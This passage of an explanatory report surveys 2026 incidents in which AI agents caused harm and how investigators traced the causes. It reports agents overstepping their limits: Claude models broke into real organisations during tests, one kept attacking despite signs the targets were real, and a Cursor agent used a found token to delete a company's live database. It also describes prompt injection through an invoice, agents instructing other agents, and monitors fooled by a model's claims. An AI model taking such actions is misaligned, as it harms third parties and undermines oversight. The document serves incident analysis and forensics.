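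The agents also gave one another instructions. METR examined a random sample of 30 agents and found that 9 had taken on work that came, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. An investigator who read only one of those nine transcripts would find a message from outside the session, followed by a harmful action, and might well diagnose prompt injection. The investigator would have to trace the message back to discover that another of OpenAI's own agents had written it.

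Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believes OpenAI had "no malicious intent". That would matter under an American hacking law that requires intentional access, but it is the opinion of a victim who had just heard OpenAI's explanation.

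### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that its environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into another company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

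Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed the activity. Without Anthropic's transcripts, they might never have known there was anything to investigate.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic inferred that the model had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. More than a month later, Anthropic acknowledged it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that some of their behaviour had been reckless.

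The change came partly from replays, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the preserved transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. When Mythos 5 saw clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked mainly because it mistakenly believed its surroundings weren't real, the clearer signs should have reduced the attacks more.

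Opus 4.7 responded differently. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it became much less likely to continue. Its actions therefore probably stemmed in part from missing information about authorisation. The researchers could not have established this from the transcript alone.

In most of the replays, the research model carried on with the attack, so it may have been luck that it stopped by itself the first time. In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that its more advanced models might respond more appropriately, because this one had stopped. A single transcript can be a poor guide to what an agent usually does.

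Anthropic tested new automatic monitors on the old transcripts and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's repeated statements that nothing real was at stake. A human investigator who starts with the agent's explanation could make the same mistake. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual results from the incident without the earlier reasoning.

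Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August its staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026, while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious. This search was far more thorough than the first, although a model from the same family did the final review.

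### A deleted database at PocketOS

These intrusions happened during tests in which the developers had asked for hacking, but PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, had asked for routine work. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the PocketOS incident to 24 April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used the token to delete the company's live database. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds.

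The database was on servers run by the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says its system treated the request like any other with a valid token. The same request could have come from an employee or an ordinary script. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but the evidence for that had to come from the agent's session, on the customer's side, because a log of requests to Railway could not have shown it.

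In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane centres his public account on the agent's own explanation of the deletion, which he presents as an admission of guilt. The explanation is much weaker evidence than the word "confession" suggests, because a model explaining an earlier action generates new text, and the wording of the question can affect the answer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about its own incident, and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its responses. The tool calls from the PocketOS session are better evidence because the agent produced them as part of the deletion.

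Model error is still a fairly secure conclusion here. Crane and Railway agree on the basic events, although Crane, whose customers had lost a service they depended on, had a reason to blame his suppliers, and Railway had a reason to blame the agent. Railway also admitted faults of its own. Its process for creating tokens did not make clear how much access each one gave. Its website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested directly by software took effect immediately.

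The remaining dispute is about carelessness. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data. If that is true, the company never knowingly gave the agent the power to delete its database, but it left the token where the agent could find it.

Crane first reported that the agent had deleted the backups along with the database. Railway later recovered the data and explained that its website had wrongly shown the backups as unavailable.

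### AgentForger and what an approval proves

PocketOS had chosen to run the agent involved in its incident, but AgentForger, a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Workspace Agents, could give an employee an agent she had never asked for. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) announced the flaw on 23 July, after OpenAI had fixed it. If an employee clicked a malicious link, ChatGPT could create an agent with her access to company systems and with approvals switched off. The agent could then check an attacker's inbox for new instructions every five minutes, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*.

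The usual records would be very misleading in such a case. They would probably show that the employee had created the agent while logged in to her own account, and that it had used permissions she had. The missing approvals could even make it look as if she had recklessly chosen to let the agent act unsupervised. To clear her, an investigator would need evidence of the link she clicked, such as her browser history, and the agent's transcript, which should contain the attacker's instructions.

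OpenAI detected no abuse of the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, but abuse would have been easy to miss because an agent created this way could look like one the employee had set up. Zenity is a security company and benefits from making such flaws sound alarming, so OpenAI's change to its product is better evidence that the flaw was real, though it does not show that anyone was harmed.

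Switching approvals back on would solve only part of the problem, because the question a user answers may not describe the action that follows. Suppose hidden text in an invoice makes the bookkeeper's agent prepare a $4,800 transfer to a stranger. The agent asks her, "Update the details for Northfield Supplies?" and she presses "Allow". The harness attaches her answer to the waiting tool call and records that she approved the transfer at 10:41.

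The record is genuine, but the bookkeeper agreed to a change of details, not to a payment. If the harness stored only the tool call and her answer, the record would look like clear proof that she approved the transfer. An investigator would need the exact words on her screen, the action that followed, and a reliable link between the two.

It also matters whether the model or the harness wrote the approval question. If the model wrote it, the hidden text in the invoice could have influenced the wording. If the harness built it directly from the tool call and displayed the amount and account number, the attacker would find it harder to disguise the payment. Even then, the bookkeeper might recognise the supplier's name and miss a changed account number. Her approval would show that she wanted to pay Northfield, but not that she wanted to pay into that account.

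### Meta's account-support assistant

In the spring of 2026, attackers could ask Instagram's own assistant for help taking over accounts, without having to hide anything from users. Meta, which owns Instagram, had an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the tool sent password reset links to email addresses with no connection to the account. Anyone who received such a link could take over the account unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

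Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports that the breach began on 17 April, according to Meta's filing in Maine, and that Meta discovered it on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* list 20,225 people as affected. But Meta called its Nebraska count an upper bound because account owners might have made some of the logins themselves, and SecurityWeek applied the same caution to the national total.

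Meta ran both the support tool and the accounts, and it could identify accounts without two-factor authentication whose passwords someone had reset through the tool. Even so, it could not always tell whether the person who then logged in was a thief or an owner who had forgotten the password.

Meta maintains in its letter that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate part of the code. SecurityWeek wrote that hackers had simply asked Meta's chatbot to link their email address to someone else's account. These descriptions are compatible, since the assistant may have handled each request as its designers intended while the system behind it failed to check whether the person asking had any right to the account. But Meta had a commercial reason to blame an ordinary bug rather than its AI product, and its letter includes no transcripts that would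 let outsiders judge how the assistant responded.

The attackers made their requests openly, and the system treated them as the account owners because it did not check their identity. The owners had asked for nothing, and nobody had to plant instructions in material the assistant was reading. The incident was a failure of authority design, meaning the rules about who may tell an agent to do what, and it does not fit the usual explanations for an agent's harmful action very well. An investigator looking for a hidden command or a faulty model decision could miss the cause.

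### Who investigates and who publishes

Nearly all of these accounts come from companies that had something to lose or gain and that decided how much to publish. In late July, Forlini (2026) compared Hugging Face's and OpenAI's disclosures in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face, the victim, had by then released a 23-page report, but OpenAI did not release its detailed report until August. Anyone who judged the incident in July therefore had to rely mainly on Hugging Face, which could not see the agents' instructions.

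Outside investigators can reduce this problem, but they depend on the company for access. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which set the range of dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own handling of the incident. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. METR acknowledges in the report that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgements during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

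Incidents also become public only if someone notices the harm. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had made an announcement, and OpenAI's investigators made the connection with help from Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion on its own. If Hugging Face had missed it, the victims in Anthropic's case might still not know that Claude had been in their systems. Published incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm.

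These investigations are an even worse guide to how often users are to blame. None concluded that an account holder had secretly wanted the harmful act, but a company that reaches that conclusion about a customer has little reason to publish a technical report. It is more likely to refuse a refund, close the account or call the police.

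## What an installed AI agent leaves on disk

Anthropic could check its incidents against hundreds of millions of stored transcripts, but someone investigating the bookkeeper's disputed payment may have little besides her computer, and would depend heavily on what the agent saved there. Gruber and Hilgert determined what OpenClaw saves, in what they describe as the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant.

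### Comparing the disk before and after

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. They then installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and performed a series of known actions. They set up the agent, sent it text and voice messages, added calendar events and had it start sub-agents, temporary helpers that take over part of a task. After each action, they copied the whole disk.

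A script compared each copy with the previous one and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps. Gruber and Hilgert filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed.

Gruber and Hilgert knew what had caused each change because they had just performed each action. An examiner in a real case usually gets one copy of the disk, made after the event, and has to infer the actions from the files. The study provides a catalogue for doing so, but it covers only files on disk on one Linux system. Gruber and Hilgert left out working memory, network traffic and the companion phone apps, and they did not test how long the traces last.

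### Requests, tool calls and results

The transcript is the most useful trace. In the tested version, OpenClaw stored each session's transcript as a text file with one entry per line. Each tool call had an identifier. The entry for the call's result included the same identifier, the output, the time and whether there had been an error.

An examiner can use these pairs of tool calls and results to separate a payment the agent attempted from one it completed. A call without a result shows only that the model generated a request for the payment. Even a successful result needs checking against the bank's log, because a browser tool may report success after only clicking a button.

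The examiner works backwards through the transcript from the tool call to find where the action came from, which could be a user's message, a stored memory, a scheduled task or the agent's own previous step. OpenClaw saves the full text of each user message with the role "user". A message sent through Telegram also has a header with the time and the sender's display name, username and account number. The header could show that a request came from a colleague's account and not the bookkeeper's, but it can't show who was using the account. If the bookkeeper forwarded an invoice in the chat, OpenClaw also saved the file, so any hidden text in it may still be there.

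The transcript can contain much more than the user saw. With Google's Gemini models, for example, the tested version showed the user the final reply but not the reasoning or the details of tool calls. If a wrong account number appears only in a tool call, the transcript is good evidence that the agent used it but doesn't show that the user knew about it.

### Messages marked "user" that the agent wrote

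A sub-agent has its own transcript, where the task the main agent wrote for it appears as a message from the "user". An examiner who opened only this file might mistake "Pay $4,800 to Northfield's new account" for the bookkeeper's own instruction.

To find out who wrote a sub-agent's task, the examiner has to look for the tool call that started the sub-agent. The main transcript should contain this call, including the task text and the sub-agent's session identifier. OpenClaw also keeps a short register of sub-agents with their start and end times, but by default it removes each entry within about an hour of creating it. The sub-agent's transcript often stays on the disk after OpenClaw has removed the session from its list.

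Newer versions make the mistake less likely. According to OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, a message from one session to another still has the role "user", because some model providers' systems require it, but OpenClaw now adds a tag and a visible note that the message came from another session. The tag identifies the sending session but doesn't explain why it sent the message. If hidden text in an invoice had redirected the main agent, the examiner could follow the tag to the main agent's transcript but would have to continue the search there.

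### Schedules, memories and settings

OpenClaw keeps a list of scheduled jobs and a history of each run with its time and outcome, so an examiner can tell whether a payment at 3 a.m. came from a job. A person may still have requested that payment. If the bookkeeper set up a weekly payment run in March, she requested the April payments too, even though no message asking for them comes right before them. To tell whether she or the agent created the job, the examiner needs the older transcript from when it was created.

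The agent's memory consists mainly of plain text files. Each day has its own file of notes, and the agent is instructed to read the two most recent files when a session starts. Other files hold long-term memories and details about the user, such as current projects. Any of these files could contain a false note that a supplier has changed banks.

When the agent edits a memory file with its own tools, the transcript records the edit, so the examiner can rebuild earlier versions of the file and find the session in which the false note first appeared. The transcript doesn't record changes made by malware or by the user in a text editor. If the note is in the file and no transcript shows the agent writing it, it may have been added in one of these ways. But the transcript that recorded the edit could also have been lost or deleted, so the examiner first has to establish that the set of transcripts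 is complete.

OpenClaw also backs up its settings file, and each backup has the date of the last change. To learn whether the agent could pay without approval on a given day, an examiner can take the latest backup from before that day and compare it with the next one to see what changed afterwards. The backups may show that approvals were switched off after an earlier mistake, which is relevant to whether the user was reckless. But they don't show who made the change, and an agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own settings.

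### A call in the log but not in the transcript

OpenClaw writes a separate runtime log that records when each tool call starts and ends. The log and the transcript use the same call identifiers, so they can be compared. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, and the transcript covers that time, someone may have deleted the entry from the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert published a free tool that automates this comparison.

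A mismatch can have an innocent explanation. The call may belong to a sub-agent or scheduled job with its own transcript, or OpenClaw may have crashed before saving the entry. The transcript's structure can help distinguish these cases from deletion, because each entry contains the identifier of a parent entry, normally the one before it. If someone deletes an entry from the middle, the next entry points to a parent that no longer exists, unless the person also repairs the link.

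If the log and the transcript agree, that is only weak evidence that neither has been altered, since anyone who can edit one can usually edit the other. Tamper-evident logs make later changes detectable.

The comparison is also possible only for a short time. Each time it started, the tested version deleted log files more than 24 hours old. If the bookkeeper notices the missing money after two days and restarts the agent to ask what happened, she may destroy the one record that could have exposed tampering. An examiner should therefore copy the disk before anyone restarts OpenClaw.

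### How long the traces last

OpenClaw now keeps transcripts in a database instead of text files, and it saves some information that the version Gruber and Hilgert tested did not. The table compares that version with the default settings in OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*, *Logging* and *Trajectory bundles* documentation.

| Record | Tested version | Default in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
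| Transcript | Text file for each session | Database entries |
| Deleted conversation | Renamed file, still readable | Compressed archive with no age limit, though OpenClaw may delete the oldest to save space |
| Runtime log | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| History of scheduled runs | Text file for each job | 7 days |
| Context sent to the model | No reliable record | Up to 14 days, with a size limit for each session |

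OpenClaw archives a deleted conversation and puts the time of deletion in the file's name. If the bookkeeper deleted a conversation after the bank began asking questions, the examiner may find both the conversation and the time she deleted it. Scheduled payments are harder to trace, because a customer who reads her bank statement once a month may discover a payment long after OpenClaw has removed the history of the run that made it.

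The records may also be on a different computer. Gruber and Hilgert chose Linux partly because people often run OpenClaw on rented cloud machines. The database is then on the remote machine, according to OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*, so an examiner who has only the user's laptop will not find the current sessions.

### What the model had in front of it

The tested version of OpenClaw did not store the exact context it had sent to the model, which Gruber and Hilgert considered one of the main limits on any reconstruction. An examiner could find the user's message and the reply but not be sure which memories, standing instructions and tools the model had at the time, because the memory files and settings might have changed since. In a long session, OpenClaw also replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, so a warning the user gave in the morning may be missing from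 the context by the afternoon. The transcript marks where these replacements happened.

OpenClaw now largely fills this gap for recent sessions. By default it records the prompt, the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the list of tools that it sent to the model. For the invoice payment, an examiner could check whether the false note about the supplier's bank was in the model's context or only in a file on the disk. But OpenClaw keeps at most about 10 megabytes of these records for each session, drops the oldest first and shortens very long entries. A crash can lose the latest records, and the user can turn recording off. An examiner should copy the database itself, because the export that OpenClaw produces for technical support leaves out passwords, images and other details.

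The stored transcript isn't an exact copy of what the model received. Before each run, OpenClaw repairs the conversation to suit the model provider's rules. It may, for example, leave out failed replies or insert a placeholder where a tool's result is missing. OpenClaw warns that the tool may still have run despite such a placeholder. If the connection failed after a bank made a payment but before the agent received the confirmation, an agent that tried again would have paid twice.

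Even a complete record of the context would not fully explain the action. In Gruber and Hilgert's experiments, the same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a file of routine tasks that the agent checks periodically. They attribute such differences to randomness in the model's output, varying answers from outside services and the changing context. Settings, stored credentials and the layout of folders stayed the same across runs, while the model's reasoning, its choice of tools and the notes it wrote varied.

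An agent can handle the same request in different ways, which makes missing traces harder to interpret. If an examiner finds no scheduled job, the user may still have asked for a reminder. Similarly, running the agent again and getting a different result does not show that the original transcript is false.

### Five groups of traces, and other software

Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces of an agent into five groups, which they call planes:

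- **Reasoning and cognition** covers the model's written reasoning and any change of model during a session.
- **Identity and configuration** covers the settings, permissions and standing instructions, which determine what the agent could do.
- **Knowledge and recall** covers the memories and user details that the agent had built up.
- **Communication** covers who wrote to the agent, through which channel, and what each side could see.
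- **Actions and effects** covers tool calls and their results, scheduled runs and sub-agents.

One transcript contains evidence for several groups. The list is mainly useful as a checklist. Gruber and Hilgert tested it against two earlier studies of other software. All the AI-related traces in those studies fit the five groups, but both studies had almost nothing on reasoning or actions.

Dragonas, Lambrinoudakis and Nakoutis (2024) examined the ChatGPT mobile app and recovered conversations, voice recordings, uploaded files and account details. The app ran no tools and stored no reasoning on the phone, so the traces could show what someone had asked ChatGPT but contained few actions to explain. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) reports that examiners can recover chat history even after it has been deleted.

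In the other study, *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) examined AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents that talk to one another. They gave two agents three small tasks: to write a program that counts prime numbers, an advertising email for car insurance, and examples of code that might crash a program. The user wrote the opening message, and an agent called UserProxyAgent then took the user's place in the conversation.

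Walker and colleagues could tell from the disk that someone had installed AutoGen and when, and network records showed encrypted connections to OpenAI. Some of the model's replies survived in working memory, but not consistently. The disk held little of what the agents had written to each other, because AutoGen had stopped supporting its logging function. The researchers could recover the user's opening message from the script that started the agents, but they could not establish whether a person or an agent had written the later prompts, which is what a user accused of making a harmful request would most need to know.

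Gruber and Hilgert suggest that part of this gap arose because the AutoGen study looked for traditional evidence and did not consider reasoning or tool records. That is plausible, but without a log there may have been little to find. Some other agents do keep local records. According to Anthropic's documentation, the coding agent Claude Code continuously saves its sessions to transcript files on the user's computer. An examiner still has to check each program and version, because what an agent leaves behind depends on choices its developers made for reasons unrelated to forensics.

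### Reasoning traces as evidence of why the agent acted

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they reply or call a tool. OpenClaw saves whatever part of this text the model provider returns. Gruber and Hilgert consider these reasoning traces the closest approximation to an agent's intent. For example, a trace saved just before a payment might read, "The invoice gives new bank details, so I will use those."

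OpenClaw often saves only a summary of the model's reasoning. Providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return that summary along with an encrypted version of the reasoning that an examiner cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive. But an examiner can't compare a summary with the full text, and the summary may omit a detail that seemed minor when it was written but later becomes central to a dispute.

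The full text might not reveal the cause either. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what actually led to the model's answer. In a common test, they add a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that the answer is B, and check whether the trace mentions the hint in cases where it changes the model's answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a review of this research, reports that reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20 percent of the time.

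The hint test resembles prompt injection, since in both cases text in the context changes what the model does. Suppose an examiner thinks it equally likely that hidden text did or did not cause the payment, and then finds that the trace never mentions the text. If traces omit the text 80 percent of the time when it caused the payment, and always omit it when it didn't, the chance that it did falls only from 50 to about 44 percent. The 80 percent comes from experiments with hints, not payments, so the exact result means little. But the calculation shows why a trace that doesn't mention the hidden text is poor evidence that the text had no effect.

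A trace that does mention the hidden text is more informative. If the model wrote "the document instructs me to transfer the money" before it made the transfer, it had already read the hidden text in the invoice.

Traces also seem to be more reliable for some tasks than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which the model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise links a trace's causal role to the difficulty of the task. It tests this role by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affect what the model writes next.

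This suggests that the invoice agent's trace could be a fair record of how it matched a month of invoices against a list of past payments, but a poor record of why it accepted a particular account number. The matching takes many steps, which the model may well need to write down, while copying an account number from an invoice takes only one. No experiment cited here tested this on payments, so an examiner should treat it as a reason for caution and not as a rule.

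A model's general faithfulness score would not show whether its reasoning in a particular case was faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work showing that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and structure of the reasoning. It also notes that a model can appear faithful and still leave out key factors. One study it cites found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but tested only one type of hint, in multiple-choice questions. A model's reasoning can also differ from its final answer, as *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) discusses, so an examiner should preserve both.

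A trace is more useful as a source of theories to test. *Position* (2026) warns that traces are not guaranteed to be faithful. It describes a test in which researchers change the factor that was decisive according to the trace, then check whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies. If, according to the trace, the agent made the payment because of new bank details, an examiner with the preserved inputs could replay the session with the old details. Anthropic used much the same method when it replayed its own incidents.

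Even a faithful trace would be evidence about the model, not the user. A line such as "The user wants this paid today" is the model's interpretation of a message. If the bookkeeper's message survives, the examiner should rely on that instead.

### From instructed to indeterminate

After collecting the traces, Gruber and Hilgert would place each action on a four-category scale: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it autonomously, or it is indeterminate because the evidence does not show which of these happened.

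If the bookkeeper wrote "Pay Northfield $4,800 to the account on file" and the agent did so, she directly instructed the payment. If she wrote "Sort out the suppliers before the weekend," the payment was the agent's interpretation of her request. If the agent found an overdue notice while looking for a meeting time and paid it, the payment was autonomous. If the transcript were gone and only the bank's log remained, the origin of the payment would be indeterminate.

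Ambiguous instructions will probably cause the most argument, because people use agents to avoid spelling everything out. Whether "sort out the suppliers" included payments may depend on what the agent did after earlier, similar requests and whether the bookkeeper objected. Older transcripts are the best evidence of both.

The scale measures how closely an action followed the user's request, not what caused it. It has no category for a third party's instruction. If hidden text in an invoice led to the payment, an examiner might classify the payment as autonomous, because the bookkeeper did not ask for it, and stop looking for an attacker. The same label would apply if the agent had mixed up two suppliers on its own. To tell these cases apart, the examiner has to find out which part of the context caused the payment.

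## Experiments on finding the cause of an agent's action from its logs

Researchers who test agents in a laboratory know what they gave the model, so they can check whether a method of reading the logs finds the right cause. Someone investigating a real payment cannot make that check. In experiments so far, software has often found where a value or a planted instruction entered the log, but it has been much less reliable at identifying which step went wrong or whether the model was at fault.

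### Where the account number came from

When an agent pays an account, an investigator can check where the account number appeared earlier before asking why the agent paid it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested whether language models can trace the number this way from saved records. The records came from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank in which agents pay bills and make transfers while an attacker plants text in files or transaction descriptions. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a short explanation and list the inputs it relied on, using labels such as "in-3".

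The researchers used a fixed rule to pick one action and one value from each of 96 saved runs, giving priority to recipients and account numbers. The rule did not apply to 32 of the runs, which left 64 cases. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the records for each case and reported whether the value appeared in the user's genuine request, which earlier records from outside contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited.

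The last question usually requires a binding, which here is a row in a table linking a label such as "in-3" to one exact record. In symbols, let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the set of labels the agent cited, and m the table that turns a label into a record. The answer is

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B},

meaning the records that contain the value and that the agent also cited. Without m, a reader can still answer if H or B is empty, or can report that the agent gave no list at all. That covered 36 of the 64 cases. In the other 28, a reader without the table should have answered that the evidence was insufficient.

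In one of those 28 cases, the agent opened a bill, sent money to the account number printed on it and cited "in-3". The tool log shows that the bill contained the number, so the bill is a sensible guess at what "in-3" meant. Sonnet named the bill, and the complete record confirms that it was right, but nothing Sonnet had seen ruled out another input, such as the user's own message. When the researchers added the table, Sonnet gave the same answer, which was now a finding rather than a guess because anyone could look up the label and check it.

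To score this difference, let y be the reader's answer, r the answer based on the complete record, and v the answer justified by the records shown to the reader. The value of v can be "insufficient evidence".

- Agreement: W = 1 if y = r, and 0 otherwise.
- Grounded answer: G = 1 if y = v, and 0 otherwise. A reader who rightly declines to answer therefore scores 1.
- Unsupported assertion: U = 1 if y is a definite answer where v is "insufficient evidence", or if y relies on evidence outside what the visible records support.

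For the bill, Sonnet's answer scored W = 1, G = 0 and U = 1 without the table. With the table, the same answer scored W = 1, G = 1 and U = 0. The results for all 28 cases that needed a binding were:

| Reader | Table supplied | Rightly declined | Supported answer | Unsupported assertion | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
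| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases. Of its 26 guesses, 22 were correct, but an investigator with the same incomplete records could not tell those from the four wrong ones. Checking its answers against the other model's would not have helped much either, since both models made the same correct but unsupported claim in 11 cases.

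Ordinary scoring, which measures only agreement with the complete record, misses most of the table's benefit. Across all 64 cases, adding the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that agreed with the record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number of grounded answers from 26 to 49.

Yun and colleagues also wrote a simple program that matched text and looked up labels. It correctly answered or declined to answer in every case. Even with the table, the models gave between 12 and 16 wrong or unsupported answers out of 64, so an investigator is better off using the program for this narrow task.

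The agents' explanations did not help the readers find the value. Luna found the full set of earlier records in 60 cases from the tool log alone and in 55 when it also had the explanations. When it had the explanations but not the user's request, it made nine unsupported claims about whether the request contained the value, compared with one when it had only the tool log. In a dispute, such a claim could clear or blame the user without evidence.

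A binding shows which record the agent cited, but the agent may have cited a record that had no effect on its choice. The researchers removed the tables deliberately, so their results do not show how often real systems lose them.

### Forty percent unresolved

The 64 cases came from 694 completed runs. The researchers applied fixed rules about what each task authorised and found 23 incidents and 394 runs without one. The other 277 runs (40 percent) remained unresolved.

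Attacks do not explain the unresolved runs, since 21 of the 48 runs in which the researchers had planted nothing were also unresolved. Another of the 48 contained an incident that, by elimination, looks like model error. All the runs were simple tasks in a toy bank, with complete logs and a written request from the user. If rules written in advance cannot settle what such a request allowed, they are unlikely to settle what a vaguer one, such as "sort out the suppliers", allowed.

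The most direct way to test whether a planted text caused an action is to replay the run with and without the text. Only three incidents had a recorded link to an earlier input that might have been the source, and only one case qualified for this test. The researchers ran it twice with the text and twice without, and the incident did not recur in any run. If it had recurred only with the text, that would have been some evidence that the text caused it. Because it did not recur even with the text in place, the researchers could not tell whether removing the text made a difference. Two runs per condition are also very few for an action that a model may take only occasionally. Anthropic could learn more from its replays because its models usually repeated the attack.

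### Finding the step that went wrong

Software developers have a related problem when a team of agents fails at a task and they need to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When, with 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems. The paper defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, only the earliest counts.

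Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs using this definition, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels before they discussed them. The best results from language models in 2025 were 53.5 percent accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2 percent in naming the step.

Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They named the right step in 43 to 52 percent of the short logs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25 to 39 percent of the long logs, which averaged 29. The scores on long logs are all multiples of one twenty-eighth, which suggests that there were only 28 long logs and that the best and worst models were four logs apart. The ranking is therefore unreliable, but all five models missed the step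 in most of the long logs.

How a model reads the log also affects the results. Some researchers show the model one step at a time and stop when it flags a mistake. *ReCast* (2026) reports scores of about 11 to 32 percent for this method, even with recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

Models score higher on naming the agent at fault than on finding the step where it failed, but the higher score can overstate how well they diagnose failures. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in about 60 percent of the long logs and the right step in about 7 percent, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. When a single agent has made a disputed payment, the investigator already knows which agent acted and needs to find the step.

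A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, appear to contain more information about a failure than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the faulty step in 48 percent of short logs, while the model's own best answers were right in 14 percent. An investigator could not easily use this method on a commercial model because only the provider can see its activations.

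#### Planted mistakes are too easy to find

Because labelling real failures takes so long, researchers also plant mistakes in agents' runs. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 such runs, according to *CatchBench* (2026). *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that planting a mistake leaves signs that can reveal its location. In two of the agent systems, a simple classifier given each step's reasoning in isolation identified the faulty step in 95 to 100 percent of runs. In one of these systems, the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the planted mistake, so a rule that chose the last step with any reasoning, ignoring its content, was right 99.7 percent of the time.

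Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100 percent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in ordinary reasoning after the mistake. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored only 58.8 percent but lost about four points, so its original score was a more reliable measure of its ability.

On another test set, which contains both planted and natural failures, GPT-4.1 tied with a classifier that saw only the words of the current step. Each was right about half the time. On the natural failures alone, however, GPT-4.1 found 54.5 percent and the classifier 20 percent. A company that sells a log-reading tool could therefore quote a high accuracy on planted mistakes that doesn't show how well the tool would trace an unplanned one, such as a supplier mix-up. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026)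 recommends subtracting from a method's score the score of the best rule that ignores the content, such as always naming the last step.

#### Missing inputs and different definitions

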